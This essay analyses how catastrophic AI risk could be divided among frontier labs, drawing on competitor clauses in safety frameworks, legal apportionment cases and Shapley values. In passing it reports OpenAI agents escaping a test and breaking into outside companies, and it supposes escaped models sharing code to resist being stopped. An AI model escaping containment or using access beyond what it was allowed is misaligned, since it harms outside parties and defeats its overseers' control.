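Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve it.

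These conditions are much more demanding than the 2024 ones, especially the requirement for approval by people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry-wide risk is high. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy, would presumably help decide whether the marginal argument played a major role.

#### Three commitments that depend on competitors

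An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
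| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

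None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. The collective-action problem is worst under these conditions, and they may well exist now. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on the progress it expects from future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

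### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had no competitor clause in its first safety framework, in 2023. It added a section called "Marginal risk" to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, under these conditions:

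- it has rigorously confirmed the situation
- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- it shares information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's clause of the time in one respect, since OpenAI must assess the increase in risk rather than assume it is small. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer also limits how far standards can fall. If two labs both followed this rule, neither could undercut the other, so only a lab without such a rule could start a decline in standards. But OpenAI could then lower its safeguards almost to that lab's level, because the rule doesn't specify how much more protective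 they must be.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no competitor clause. OpenAI says in it that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside it, including where OpenAI's practices exceed legal requirements. On paper, then, a careless rival should allow OpenAI to drop only its extra precautions. The protection this guarantees depends on how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

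Google DeepMind introduced the idea in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its framework, but kept a narrower one under which it may adjust its recommended level of protection against theft if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The rationale is that a thief who can get an equally capable model elsewhere gains little by stealing Google's. Google DeepMind also wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from its framework include no duty like OpenAI's to announce a change or to keep stronger safeguards than the weaker company.

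Meta's February 2025 framework includes marginal risk in its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a given catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies released models that could each help a terrorist group build the same weapon, neither model would be critical, because the group could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

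### What a company would have to know about its rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Two of these, Microsoft's and Amazon's, mainly compare a model with tools that are already available.

To lower its safeguards without raising total risk, a company would have to establish that a rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully add to the risk. The companies' frameworks don't explain how a company would establish any of this.

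Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it was still unsure whether the model needed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold applies when progress accelerates by a factor of 2, and Anthropic had reported a lower figure. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.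 If experts with inside access can't settle the question, a rival relying on public documents is unlikely to do better.

Safeguards are harder still to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and testing a rival's finished model may not reveal what the rival did before releasing it. Two companies can also get equally good protection from quite different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own precautions and underrate its competitors', and both errors make a cut in safeguards look safer than it is.

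### When lowering safeguards leaves the total unchanged

Even a company that knew everything about its rivals could raise the total risk by copying their weaker safeguards. For example, a terrorist might want a model's help with a biological weapon when one lab already offers a capable model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues name three conditions under which a second lab with an equally capable model could weaken its own safeguards without adding to the danger.

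For the second model to add no risk, the terrorist has to know about the first. They consider this questionable, because many people might know only the more famous product. Switching to the first model also has to be easy. It usually is, but some models take much more computing power or technical skill to run. Having both models must also be no more useful than having one. They think this is unlikely because models have different strengths, and someone might use one for chemistry and another for planning.

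The marginal-risk argument is weaker for accidents. Bad health advice and harm to users' mental health increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second such model harms additional people.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. A second could double the chance, because the first model's good behaviour would not restrain the second. If failures were independent, ten such models would carry a chance of about 9.6%. The chance could be lower if labs trained their models in similar ways, because the models might then fail in the same circumstances, much as the risks of A and B overlap in the three-lab example. It could also be higher, since escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to stop together than separately.

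The case for matching a careless rival's safeguards is fairly good when an attacker needs only one model and can easily get the rival's, but poor when every additional model is another chance for something to go wrong.

### Ten small increases

Now suppose that ten labs face a total risk of 5%. One after another, each relaxes a safeguard after finding that this adds one percentage point, which it considers negligible. By the time the tenth has done so, the total is 15%, three times what it was. (If the added risks are independent, it is about 14%.)

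Every lab's calculation was correct, because each used the risk that already existed as its baseline. The tenth lab compared 15% with 14% and had no reason to compare it with the original 5%. If labs judge an increase in proportion to the existing risk, later increases also look smaller. The first lab raised the risk by a fifth, and the last by only a fourteenth.

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water. Measuring against a fixed baseline, the original 5%, would reveal the rise of ten percentage points. But no single lab caused that rise, so a regulator that wanted to reverse it would need a rule for dividing the ten points among the labs.

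Standards can also fall all at once. Suppose ten labs all refuse to help with a certain weapon, and then one stops refusing. If the three conditions on misuse hold, each of the others can correctly argue that following adds almost no risk, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to follow. The safety policies themselves therefore permit a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible lab sets the standard for everyone. Afterwards, a lab that restores its safeguard alone achieves almost nothing, because attackers can still go to the other nine.

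Williams and colleagues add that a company which recognized a danger, protected against it and then stopped doing so would struggle to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. Some asbestos cases suggest that it might not help either if other companies were equally careless.

### The case for the clauses and its critics

The companies reply that restraint by one lab may achieve little or even backfire. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk" through OpenAI's own safeguards. Anthropic goes further and argues that if one lab pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace.

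Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He acknowledged that moving away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change, but argued that the existing protections had taken great effort to build, the highest level of security was out of reach, and sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

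Williams and Freund largely accept this, though they first reacted negatively to the new version. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that a company admit what it won't do.

They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was real and might have pushed governments to act. A company that reports unacceptable risk but releases the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may also use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its disclosures. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

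Critics can also question the claim that a lab which holds back simply lets its rivals set the pace. In Gan's model, rivals slowed down when one lab cut its research drastically, because the prize for leading was large. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that a lab can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes up both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's example makes others race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate. On this view, the influence a lab would lose by slowing down is worth less than Anthropic thinks.

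Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation with required risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This partly answers their criticism, although the proposal would bind no one until Congress enacted it.

Anthropic has shown some restraint without waiting for its rivals. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. This is some evidence that Anthropic is still willing to wait after dropping the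 old promise, but six weeks is short, and Amodei suggested that the company would not hold back alone while competitors passed it. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safeguards by January.

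## Average accounting: equal and proportional shares

In the three-lab example, marginal accounting leaves 24 of the 27 points of risk with nobody. Average accounting starts from the total and divides it, so nothing is left over. The simplest way is to give every lab the same amount:

equal share = v(all labs) ÷ number of labs

Here that is 27 ÷ 3, or 9 points each. The alternative is to divide the total by some measure of how much each lab does, such as its spending or its sales:

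proportional share = v(all labs) × (the lab's activity ÷ the activity of all labs)

Suppose A accounts for 50% of the activity, B for 30% and C for 20%. These figures are invented, like the risk table itself.

| Lab | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Sum | 3 | 27 | 27 |

A and B are interchangeable in the risk table, so A is no more dangerous than B there despite its larger size. A's proportional share is still 5.4 points larger than B's, because the measure of activity comes from outside the risk table and need not match it.

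Equal shares have a different weakness. They depend on who counts as a lab. If seven small companies that add nothing to the danger joined the list, each equal share would drop to 2.7 points, and A, B and C would together answer for only 8.1 points. Companies could also reduce their combined share by merging. If A and B merged and the risk stayed at 27%, the new company would answer for 13.5 points, down from the 18 that A and B had answered for separately. Proportional shares avoid both problems, since seven tiny companies have little activity and a merged company has the activity of both its parts. That is a good reason to prefer them if people can agree on what to measure.

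### What to measure

Computing power is an obvious candidate, because training and running advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The best public figures are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. It estimates how much computing power five American labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column shows each lab's share of the five-lab total.

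| Lab | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

An equal division would give each lab 20%, which would hardly change Anthropic's share but would halve SpaceXAI's. The order near the top is uncertain because Google divides its huge stock of chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses, and Epoch AI has to estimate the split. DeepMind could have been using more computing power than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

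Ranking the companies by revenue gives a different order. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November. Parekh also put the companies' commitments to future spending on computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI.

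If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only labs that counted, the division between them would be:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Computing power in use, December 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| Annual rate of revenue, autumn 2026 | 46% | 54% |
| Promised spending on computing power, autumn 2026 | 46% | 54% |

The ranking changes with the measure, though some of the difference arises because the figures are from different dates. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If their chips in use grew at those rates, OpenAI's lead would shrink to roughly 52% against 48% by the end of 2026.

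Other choices would change the shares much more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so they would pay almost none of a charge on chip owners, which would fall on companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A charge per user would probably fall heavily on OpenAI, which has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing.

Chinese developers are a harder case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American labs so far. Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so dividing the risk by revenue would give them very little of it. Yet the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai and is only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A company that gives its model away earns little from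 it and can't take it back, so revenue may be a particularly poor guide to the danger it adds.

The best measure probably depends on the danger. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as the bad health advice that Williams and colleagues discuss, users are a reasonable measure. For loss of control, computing power spent on making models more capable seems a better measure than total computing power. OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so a division by total chips would give the chips that answer customers' questions as much weight as those used to build the next model. It would also count chips used for safety research, so a lab that moved a tenth of its chips from capability work to safety would bear the same share of responsibility as before.

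Counting frontier releases would be easier, but a lab could cut its share by releasing one large model instead of three smaller ones. The count would also leave out what a lab does with models before release. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies had escaped from a test.

### What dividing the total gets right and wrong

The main advantage of average accounting is that the shares always add up to the total, whichever measure one picks, so a levy can collect the whole charge. A lab also can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that others were doing the same thing. If A and B were perfect duplicates with a combined risk of 24%, each would have a marginal contribution of zero but an equal share of 12 percentage points.

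Average accounting also needs very little information. The risk table for three labs has eight rows, and the table for ten labs would have 1,024. Average accounting uses only the row in which every lab is present, which describes the actual world. That one number is hard to estimate, but estimating it doesn't require guessing what the industry would look like if Anthropic and Google had never entered it.

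Because average accounting ignores the other rows, it cannot reflect how one lab affects the rest. C's presence lowers the risk from 30% to 27%, yet C still gets 9 points under equal shares or 5.4 under proportional shares. If C grew to half the activity while the risk stayed the same, its proportional share would rise to 13.5 points, the largest of the three. No activity measure can fix this, because dividing a positive total in proportion to positive amounts of activity never gives a negative share. A critic of safety-focused labs may not mind, since the critic doesn't believe that C reduces the risk from its rivals.

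A careless lab and a careful lab of the same size also get the same share, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose A drops a precaution and the total risk rises from 27% to 30%. Under equal shares, A's portion rises by only one point, and B and C each take on another point though they changed nothing. A levy on equal shares would charge A for only a third of the risk it added, a problem much like the hazard externality in Gan's model.

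One remedy is to weight activity by how dangerous it is. If a unit of C's activity were half as dangerous as a unit of A's or B's, the weights would be 50, 30 and 10, and the 27 points would divide into 15, 9 and 3. This is fairer to C but loses much of the method's simplicity, because somebody has to decide that C is half as dangerous, and every lab has a reason to dispute its own weight. C's share is still positive because the weights reflect only how dangerous C's own work is, not its effect on A and B.

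### The "but for" test

Judges have been dividing responsibility for harm among several contributors for decades. They normally begin with the "but for" test, which requires a victim to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is close to marginal accounting, but it applies to a single past event and gives a yes-or-no answer.

English courts sometimes accept statistics in place of direct proof. The Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) explains that a defendant who more than doubled the risk of an injury probably caused it. Under this test, none of the three labs would be liable if the catastrophe happened and the survivors sued. A raised the risk by only an eighth, from 24% to 27%. The case against B fails for the same reason, and C lowered the risk. Yet the catastrophe would not have happened without the three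 labs.

The test also fails when one of the defendants certainly caused the harm but nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. It was equally likely to have come from either hunter. The court held both liable for the full damages unless one could clear himself, because otherwise the injured man would have received nothing.

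### Market shares: Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories

The two-hunter rule is hard to apply when many parties could have caused the harm. Judith Sindell had developed a malignant tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and a generation later nobody could say whose pills her mother had taken. Sindell sued eleven of the companies, and five were still in the case when it reached the state's highest court.

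In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California thought it unfair to make any one of the five companies pay all the damages, since it was quite possible that none of them had made the pills. Instead, a victim had to sue companies that together had sold a "substantial share" of the drug for this purpose, and each would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share. A company could escape by proving that it couldn't have made the pills. One had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

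The judges reasoned that each company's payments would roughly equal the harm done by its own pills. A company with a tenth of the market probably harmed about one in ten victims. If it pays a tenth of the damages to each of ten similar victims, its payments add up to one victim's full damages.

The decision was four to three. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay even though it very likely had played no part in the injury. He also complained that the majority never said how large a "substantial" share had to be.

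The more serious difficulty for AI is that this reasoning depends on the pills being identical. Every company used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was also the chance that it had made the harmful pill. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their makers protect them, so a lab with 20% of the revenue might create far more or far less than 20% of the danger. An AI disaster might also be easier to trace than a pill swallowed decades ago. If investigators knew whose model had escaped, an ordinary lawsuit against that lab might succeed. Liability would then not need to be divided, and the rivals whose competition had hurried the lab would pay nothing.

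### Asbestos and who pays for the bankrupt

When harm is divided into shares, some contributors may be unable to pay theirs. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victim loses whatever the missing or bankrupt ones owed. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. British law has switched back and forth between these rules for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after a worker inhales it.

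A worker who had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs could not prove which employer's dust had caused the disease, so under the "but for" test the worker lost against all of them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned that result. It held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk of the disease, even without proof that the employer had caused the disease.

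Lord Bingham, one of the judges, reasoned that under the old rule an employer could make itself immune from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had already exposed. A lab that joins an already dangerous race and points to the existing danger is making a similar argument. The comparison is imperfect because a lab may intend to reduce the danger, while Lord Bingham's hypothetical employer only wants to avoid paying.

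*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords chose proportionate liability. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos in two jobs and then while working for himself, and one of the employers was insolvent. Lord Hoffmann compared the risk to a raffle, in which someone who buys a whole book of tickets has a larger and separate chance of winning. He argued that someone who certainly caused an injury has no claim to pay less because others caused it too, but that it is unfair to charge the full amount to a company that only may have caused it.

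The judges expected shares to be usually measured by length of exposure, adjusted for how heavy the exposure was and the type of asbestos. This is a weighted proportional share. They also divided the risk among all its sources, including insolvent companies and Mr Barker's own period of self-employment, so that no defendant paid for anyone else's part. For AI labs, this would mean counting every developer in the world, including those that no court or regulator could reach.

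In one of the cases decided alongside Barker's, two of Mr Patterson's four employers were responsible for 83.22% of his exposure, and both they and their insurers were insolvent. Under this rule, his family could collect only £16.78 of every £100 of damages.

Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma less than three months after the judgment. The Department for Constitutional Affairs' explanatory notes to the new law, *Compensation Act 2006* (2006), give the reasons. Proportionate liability left the victim to bear the risk that an employer was insolvent. In practice it also meant tracing every employer, or suing them one at a time, while the victim was dying. Under the Act, any responsible employer owes the full amount and can then seek contributions from the others, which a court normally sets by relative length of exposure. Defendants therefore still divide the damages among themselves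 proportionally, but the loss from missing defendants now falls on the companies that can still pay instead of on the victims.

The Act covers only mesothelioma, so the rule from *Barker* still applies to lung cancer. James Heneghan died of lung cancer after breathing asbestos in a series of jobs, and his son sued six of the employers. Each accounted for between 2.5% and 10.1% of his total exposure, and together they accounted for 35.2%. Another employer, which nobody had sued, accounted for 56%. The family received £61,600, which is 35.2% of the full damages of £175,000. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the only legally relevant difference between the two diseases was that Parliament had changed the rule for mesothelioma.

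In an AI disaster, the share that a bankrupt lab can't pay could be large. Suppose the survivors win damages from A, B and C in proportion to their activity, and A, which did half the activity, is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the survivors lose half the money. Under joint and several liability, they can collect everything from C, even though C was the most careful and did only a fifth of the activity, and C may never recover A's half. Joint and several liability gives each lab a financial reason to worry about how careful and solvent its rivals are, which might be useful in a race, but it can make a careful lab pay for much more than its share.

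The asbestos rule also applies only once someone is ill. Lord Hoffmann noted that a worker could not use it to sue for exposure to risk alone. On that approach, nobody could sue the three labs over their 27% chance of catastrophe before a catastrophe happened, and only something like a levy could charge them earlier.

### Many contributors to climate change

Climate change is a closer match for a risk that a whole industry builds up together, since no single country's emissions would produce it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered how to assign responsibility for it in a 2025 advisory opinion. Some countries had argued that the causes were too diffuse to link one country's conduct to particular damage, while others wanted the court to presume the link.

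The judges rejected both positions. They found it scientifically possible to work out each country's past and present contribution to global emissions. A country that suffers damage can hold one responsible country to account without pursuing all the others, and the existence of other causes does not by itself excuse anyone from paying compensation. But the injured country must still show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful conduct and the damage. The judges admitted that this link is weaker than for local pollution and left it to be argued case by case. They did not set any country's share or offer a formula for calculating one.

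They also separated the size of a contribution from whether it was wrong. In their view, a country does wrong by breaching an obligation, for instance by failing to regulate polluting companies with proper care, and not by the emissions themselves. It is not responsible merely because harm happened despite its efforts. Proof of damage is needed only to claim compensation, not to establish responsibility.

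Applied to AI, this approach would partly answer the objection that careful and careless labs of the same size get the same share. A lab's conduct would determine whether it had done wrong. If it had, its share of the industry's activity would be evidence of how much it should pay. A careful lab could therefore have a large causal share and owe nothing.

The comparison with carbon emissions is weaker for measuring shares. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so adding up tonnes makes sense. A thousand chips can train a more dangerous model or test the safeguards on an existing one, but adding up chips treats both uses the same.

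## Shapley accounting: averaging over every order of entry

Average accounting uses one row of the risk table, marginal accounting uses a few more, and Shapley accounting uses all of them. Shapley accounting treats the labs as entering the race one at a time and assigns each lab the change in risk when it enters.

If A, B and C enter in that order, A raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 24%, B raises it to 30%, and C lowers it to 27%. Their contributions are 24, 6 and −3 percentage points. If C comes first, then A, then B, C adds 12 points, A adds 12 and B adds 3. The contributions change because, when a lab enters late, others already pose much of the danger it would bring. Averaging over all six possible orders removes the effect of when each lab enters.

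| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 | 6 | −3 | 27 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 24 | −3 | 27 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 24 | 0 | 27 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 |

A and B each have a Shapley share of 12 points, and C has 3. Every order ends with all three labs present, so every row adds up to 27 and the averages do too. C's share is positive only because of the two orders in which it enters first. In the other four, C either changes nothing or lowers the risk.

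### The formula

Listing the orders becomes tedious with more labs, so the usual formula groups together the orders in which a lab joins the same set of predecessors. The Shapley share of lab i is the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of:

[s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of labs and s is the number of labs in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1 by convention. The second bracket is the risk that lab i adds when it joins the group S. The first bracket weights that risk by the fraction of all orders in which exactly the labs in S enter before i. The labs before i can be arranged in s! ways and those after it in (n − s − 1)! ways, so this happens in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! possible orders.

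C can enter first (weight 1/3), after only A (1/6), after only B (1/6), or after both (1/3). Its share is therefore 1/3 × 12 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × (−3) = 4 − 1 = 3 points.

The last term is C's marginal contribution, the difference between the actual world and the world without C. With n labs, its weight in C's share is 1/n. With ten labs, that would be only a tenth, and the other nine-tenths of the weight would go to comparisons between two hypothetical worlds.

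### Why these shares and no others

Shapley's 1953 paper set out conditions that a division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them. In terms of labs and risk, they are:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two labs that add the same amount to every group have equal shares.
- A lab that never changes the risk, whichever group it joins, has a share of zero.
- When two problems are combined, each lab's share of the combination is the sum of its shares of the two.

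(Shapley counted three conditions, because a single one covered both the total and the labs that change nothing, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out.)

The easiest way to see why only one rule survives is to split the risk table into parts. A alone creates 24 points of risk and B alone creates 24, but together they create 30 rather than 48, a joint effect of −18. The same subtraction gives −12 for A and C and −12 for B and C. The three labs' separate risks and these joint effects add up to 18, but the actual total is 27, so another 9 points appear only when all three labs are present.

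| Part of the risk | Size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| C alone | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Joint effect of A and B | −18 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Joint effect of A and C | −12 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Joint effect of B and C | −12 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Joint effect of all three | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

The labs that produce each part are interchangeable, and the other labs make no difference to it. The conditions therefore require that part to be split equally among the labs that produce it, with nothing assigned to the rest. The condition on combined problems then allows the columns to be added up, which gives the same result as averaging over the six orders.

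### Do the conditions suit risk and blame?

Shapley considered players who cooperate to earn something and want to divide the gains. Labs that endanger the public are a different case, so each condition needs its own defence. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, offer such a defence for tort law, the law under which victims sue for harm.

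They think it obvious that the shares should add up, because a victim should recover the whole loss and no more. A government that wants to collect a levy for the whole risk also needs shares that add up. But such shares may give the wrong incentives. Take the two labs that are harmless alone and create a 10% risk by racing. Either could remove the whole risk by leaving, so each would have to be charged for all 10 points to bear the full effect of staying. Shapley accounting charges each of them 5. Ferey and Dehez (2016) acknowledge this trade-off in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. Minimizing the total cost to society can require wrongdoers to pay more between them than the damage they did, which Ferey and Dehez think many people would find unfair.

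*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favourable to Shapley shares, finding that they give injurers the best incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. That reason is weak for AI catastrophes, because the victims may be dead and the labs may be unable to pay.

The condition that equal contributors get equal shares requires somebody to decide what makes two labs equal. A and B are equal in the risk table. If A's managers had hidden a dangerous flaw and B's had reported one, most people would blame A more, but the Shapley shares would still be 12 each. The condition works for causal share, which is all the risk table describes, but not for blame.

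Shapley accounting gives a zero share to anyone who never makes a difference, and nobody is likely to object to that. In Ferey and Dehez's example, three people push a parked car off a mountain while a man named Smith speeds on a distant highway. Smith is behaving badly but has no part in the damage, so his share is zero. Any two of the three people could have pushed the car off, so each of them has a marginal contribution of zero. But each would make the difference if only one other person were pushing, so Ferey and Dehez assign each a third of the damage. For the same reason, two labs that perfectly duplicated each other's 24% risk would have Shapley shares of 12 points each. This is the main advantage of Shapley accounting over marginal accounting. It also improves on equal shares, because seven small companies that add nothing to the danger would have shares of zero and would not reduce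 anyone else's.

The condition on combined problems is the least intuitive. Ferey and Dehez imagine three polluters whose waste destroys two fish farms. A court could hear one case about both farms or a separate case about each, and no polluter should pay more or less because of that choice. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, on firms that conspire to overcharge their customers, gives much the same reason. The condition applies less neatly to chances of catastrophe. Two independent dangers of 10% each make a 19% chance that at least one occurs, so the labs' shares of the separate dangers would total 20 percentage points, but there are only 19 to divide. Expected losses do add up, so it would be better to divide those when setting a levy.

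This condition also determines how one lab's carelessness changes each lab's share. Suppose A drops a precaution and the total risk rises from 27% to 30%. If the change adds 3 points to the risk whichever other labs are racing, even if none are, A's Shapley share rises by the full 3 points and the others' stay the same. If the extra risk arises only when all three labs race, each lab's share rises by 1 point, as it would under equal shares. So a Shapley levy could punish a careless lab much more precisely than an equal levy, but only if the regulator also knew how A's carelessness would have affected the risk had other labs been absent.

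### Dividing damages between wrongdoers

Ferey and Dehez argue that courts sometimes use Shapley's reasoning without knowing it. In the 2001 English case *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a woman with a leg weakened by childhood polio tripped on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank where she worked. Her doctors then negligently advised amputating the leg. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the extra harm from the amputation at £112,008.

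Without the fall she would not have been in the doctors' care, so the hospital trust alone would have caused no damage. The bank alone would have caused £53,945 of damage, and the two together caused £165,953. The court made the bank pay for the fall and a quarter of the amputation, and the trust pay for the other three-quarters.

| Accounting | Bank | Hospital trust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |
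| Shapley share | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |

An ordinary Shapley share splits the cost of the amputation equally. The court's division is a weighted Shapley share, which splits a joint effect unequally, here because the judges thought the doctors were much more responsible for it. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) describes this as sharing damage on two bases, causation and misconduct. An influential American restatement of tort law likewise recommends that the factfinder first separate the parts of the damage that different people caused, then assign each person a percentage of responsibility for each part. Causation and blame are assessed separately but combined into a single amount for each person.

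The method can backfire when dangers overlap. If a regulator thinks C less blameworthy than A and B and gives it half their weight, C's share rises from 3 points to 5.8. In *Webb* the joint effect was extra harm, so a smaller weight meant a smaller share. In the three-lab example, most of the joint effects are reductions, because the labs partly duplicate one another's danger, so a smaller weight gives C less of the reduction.

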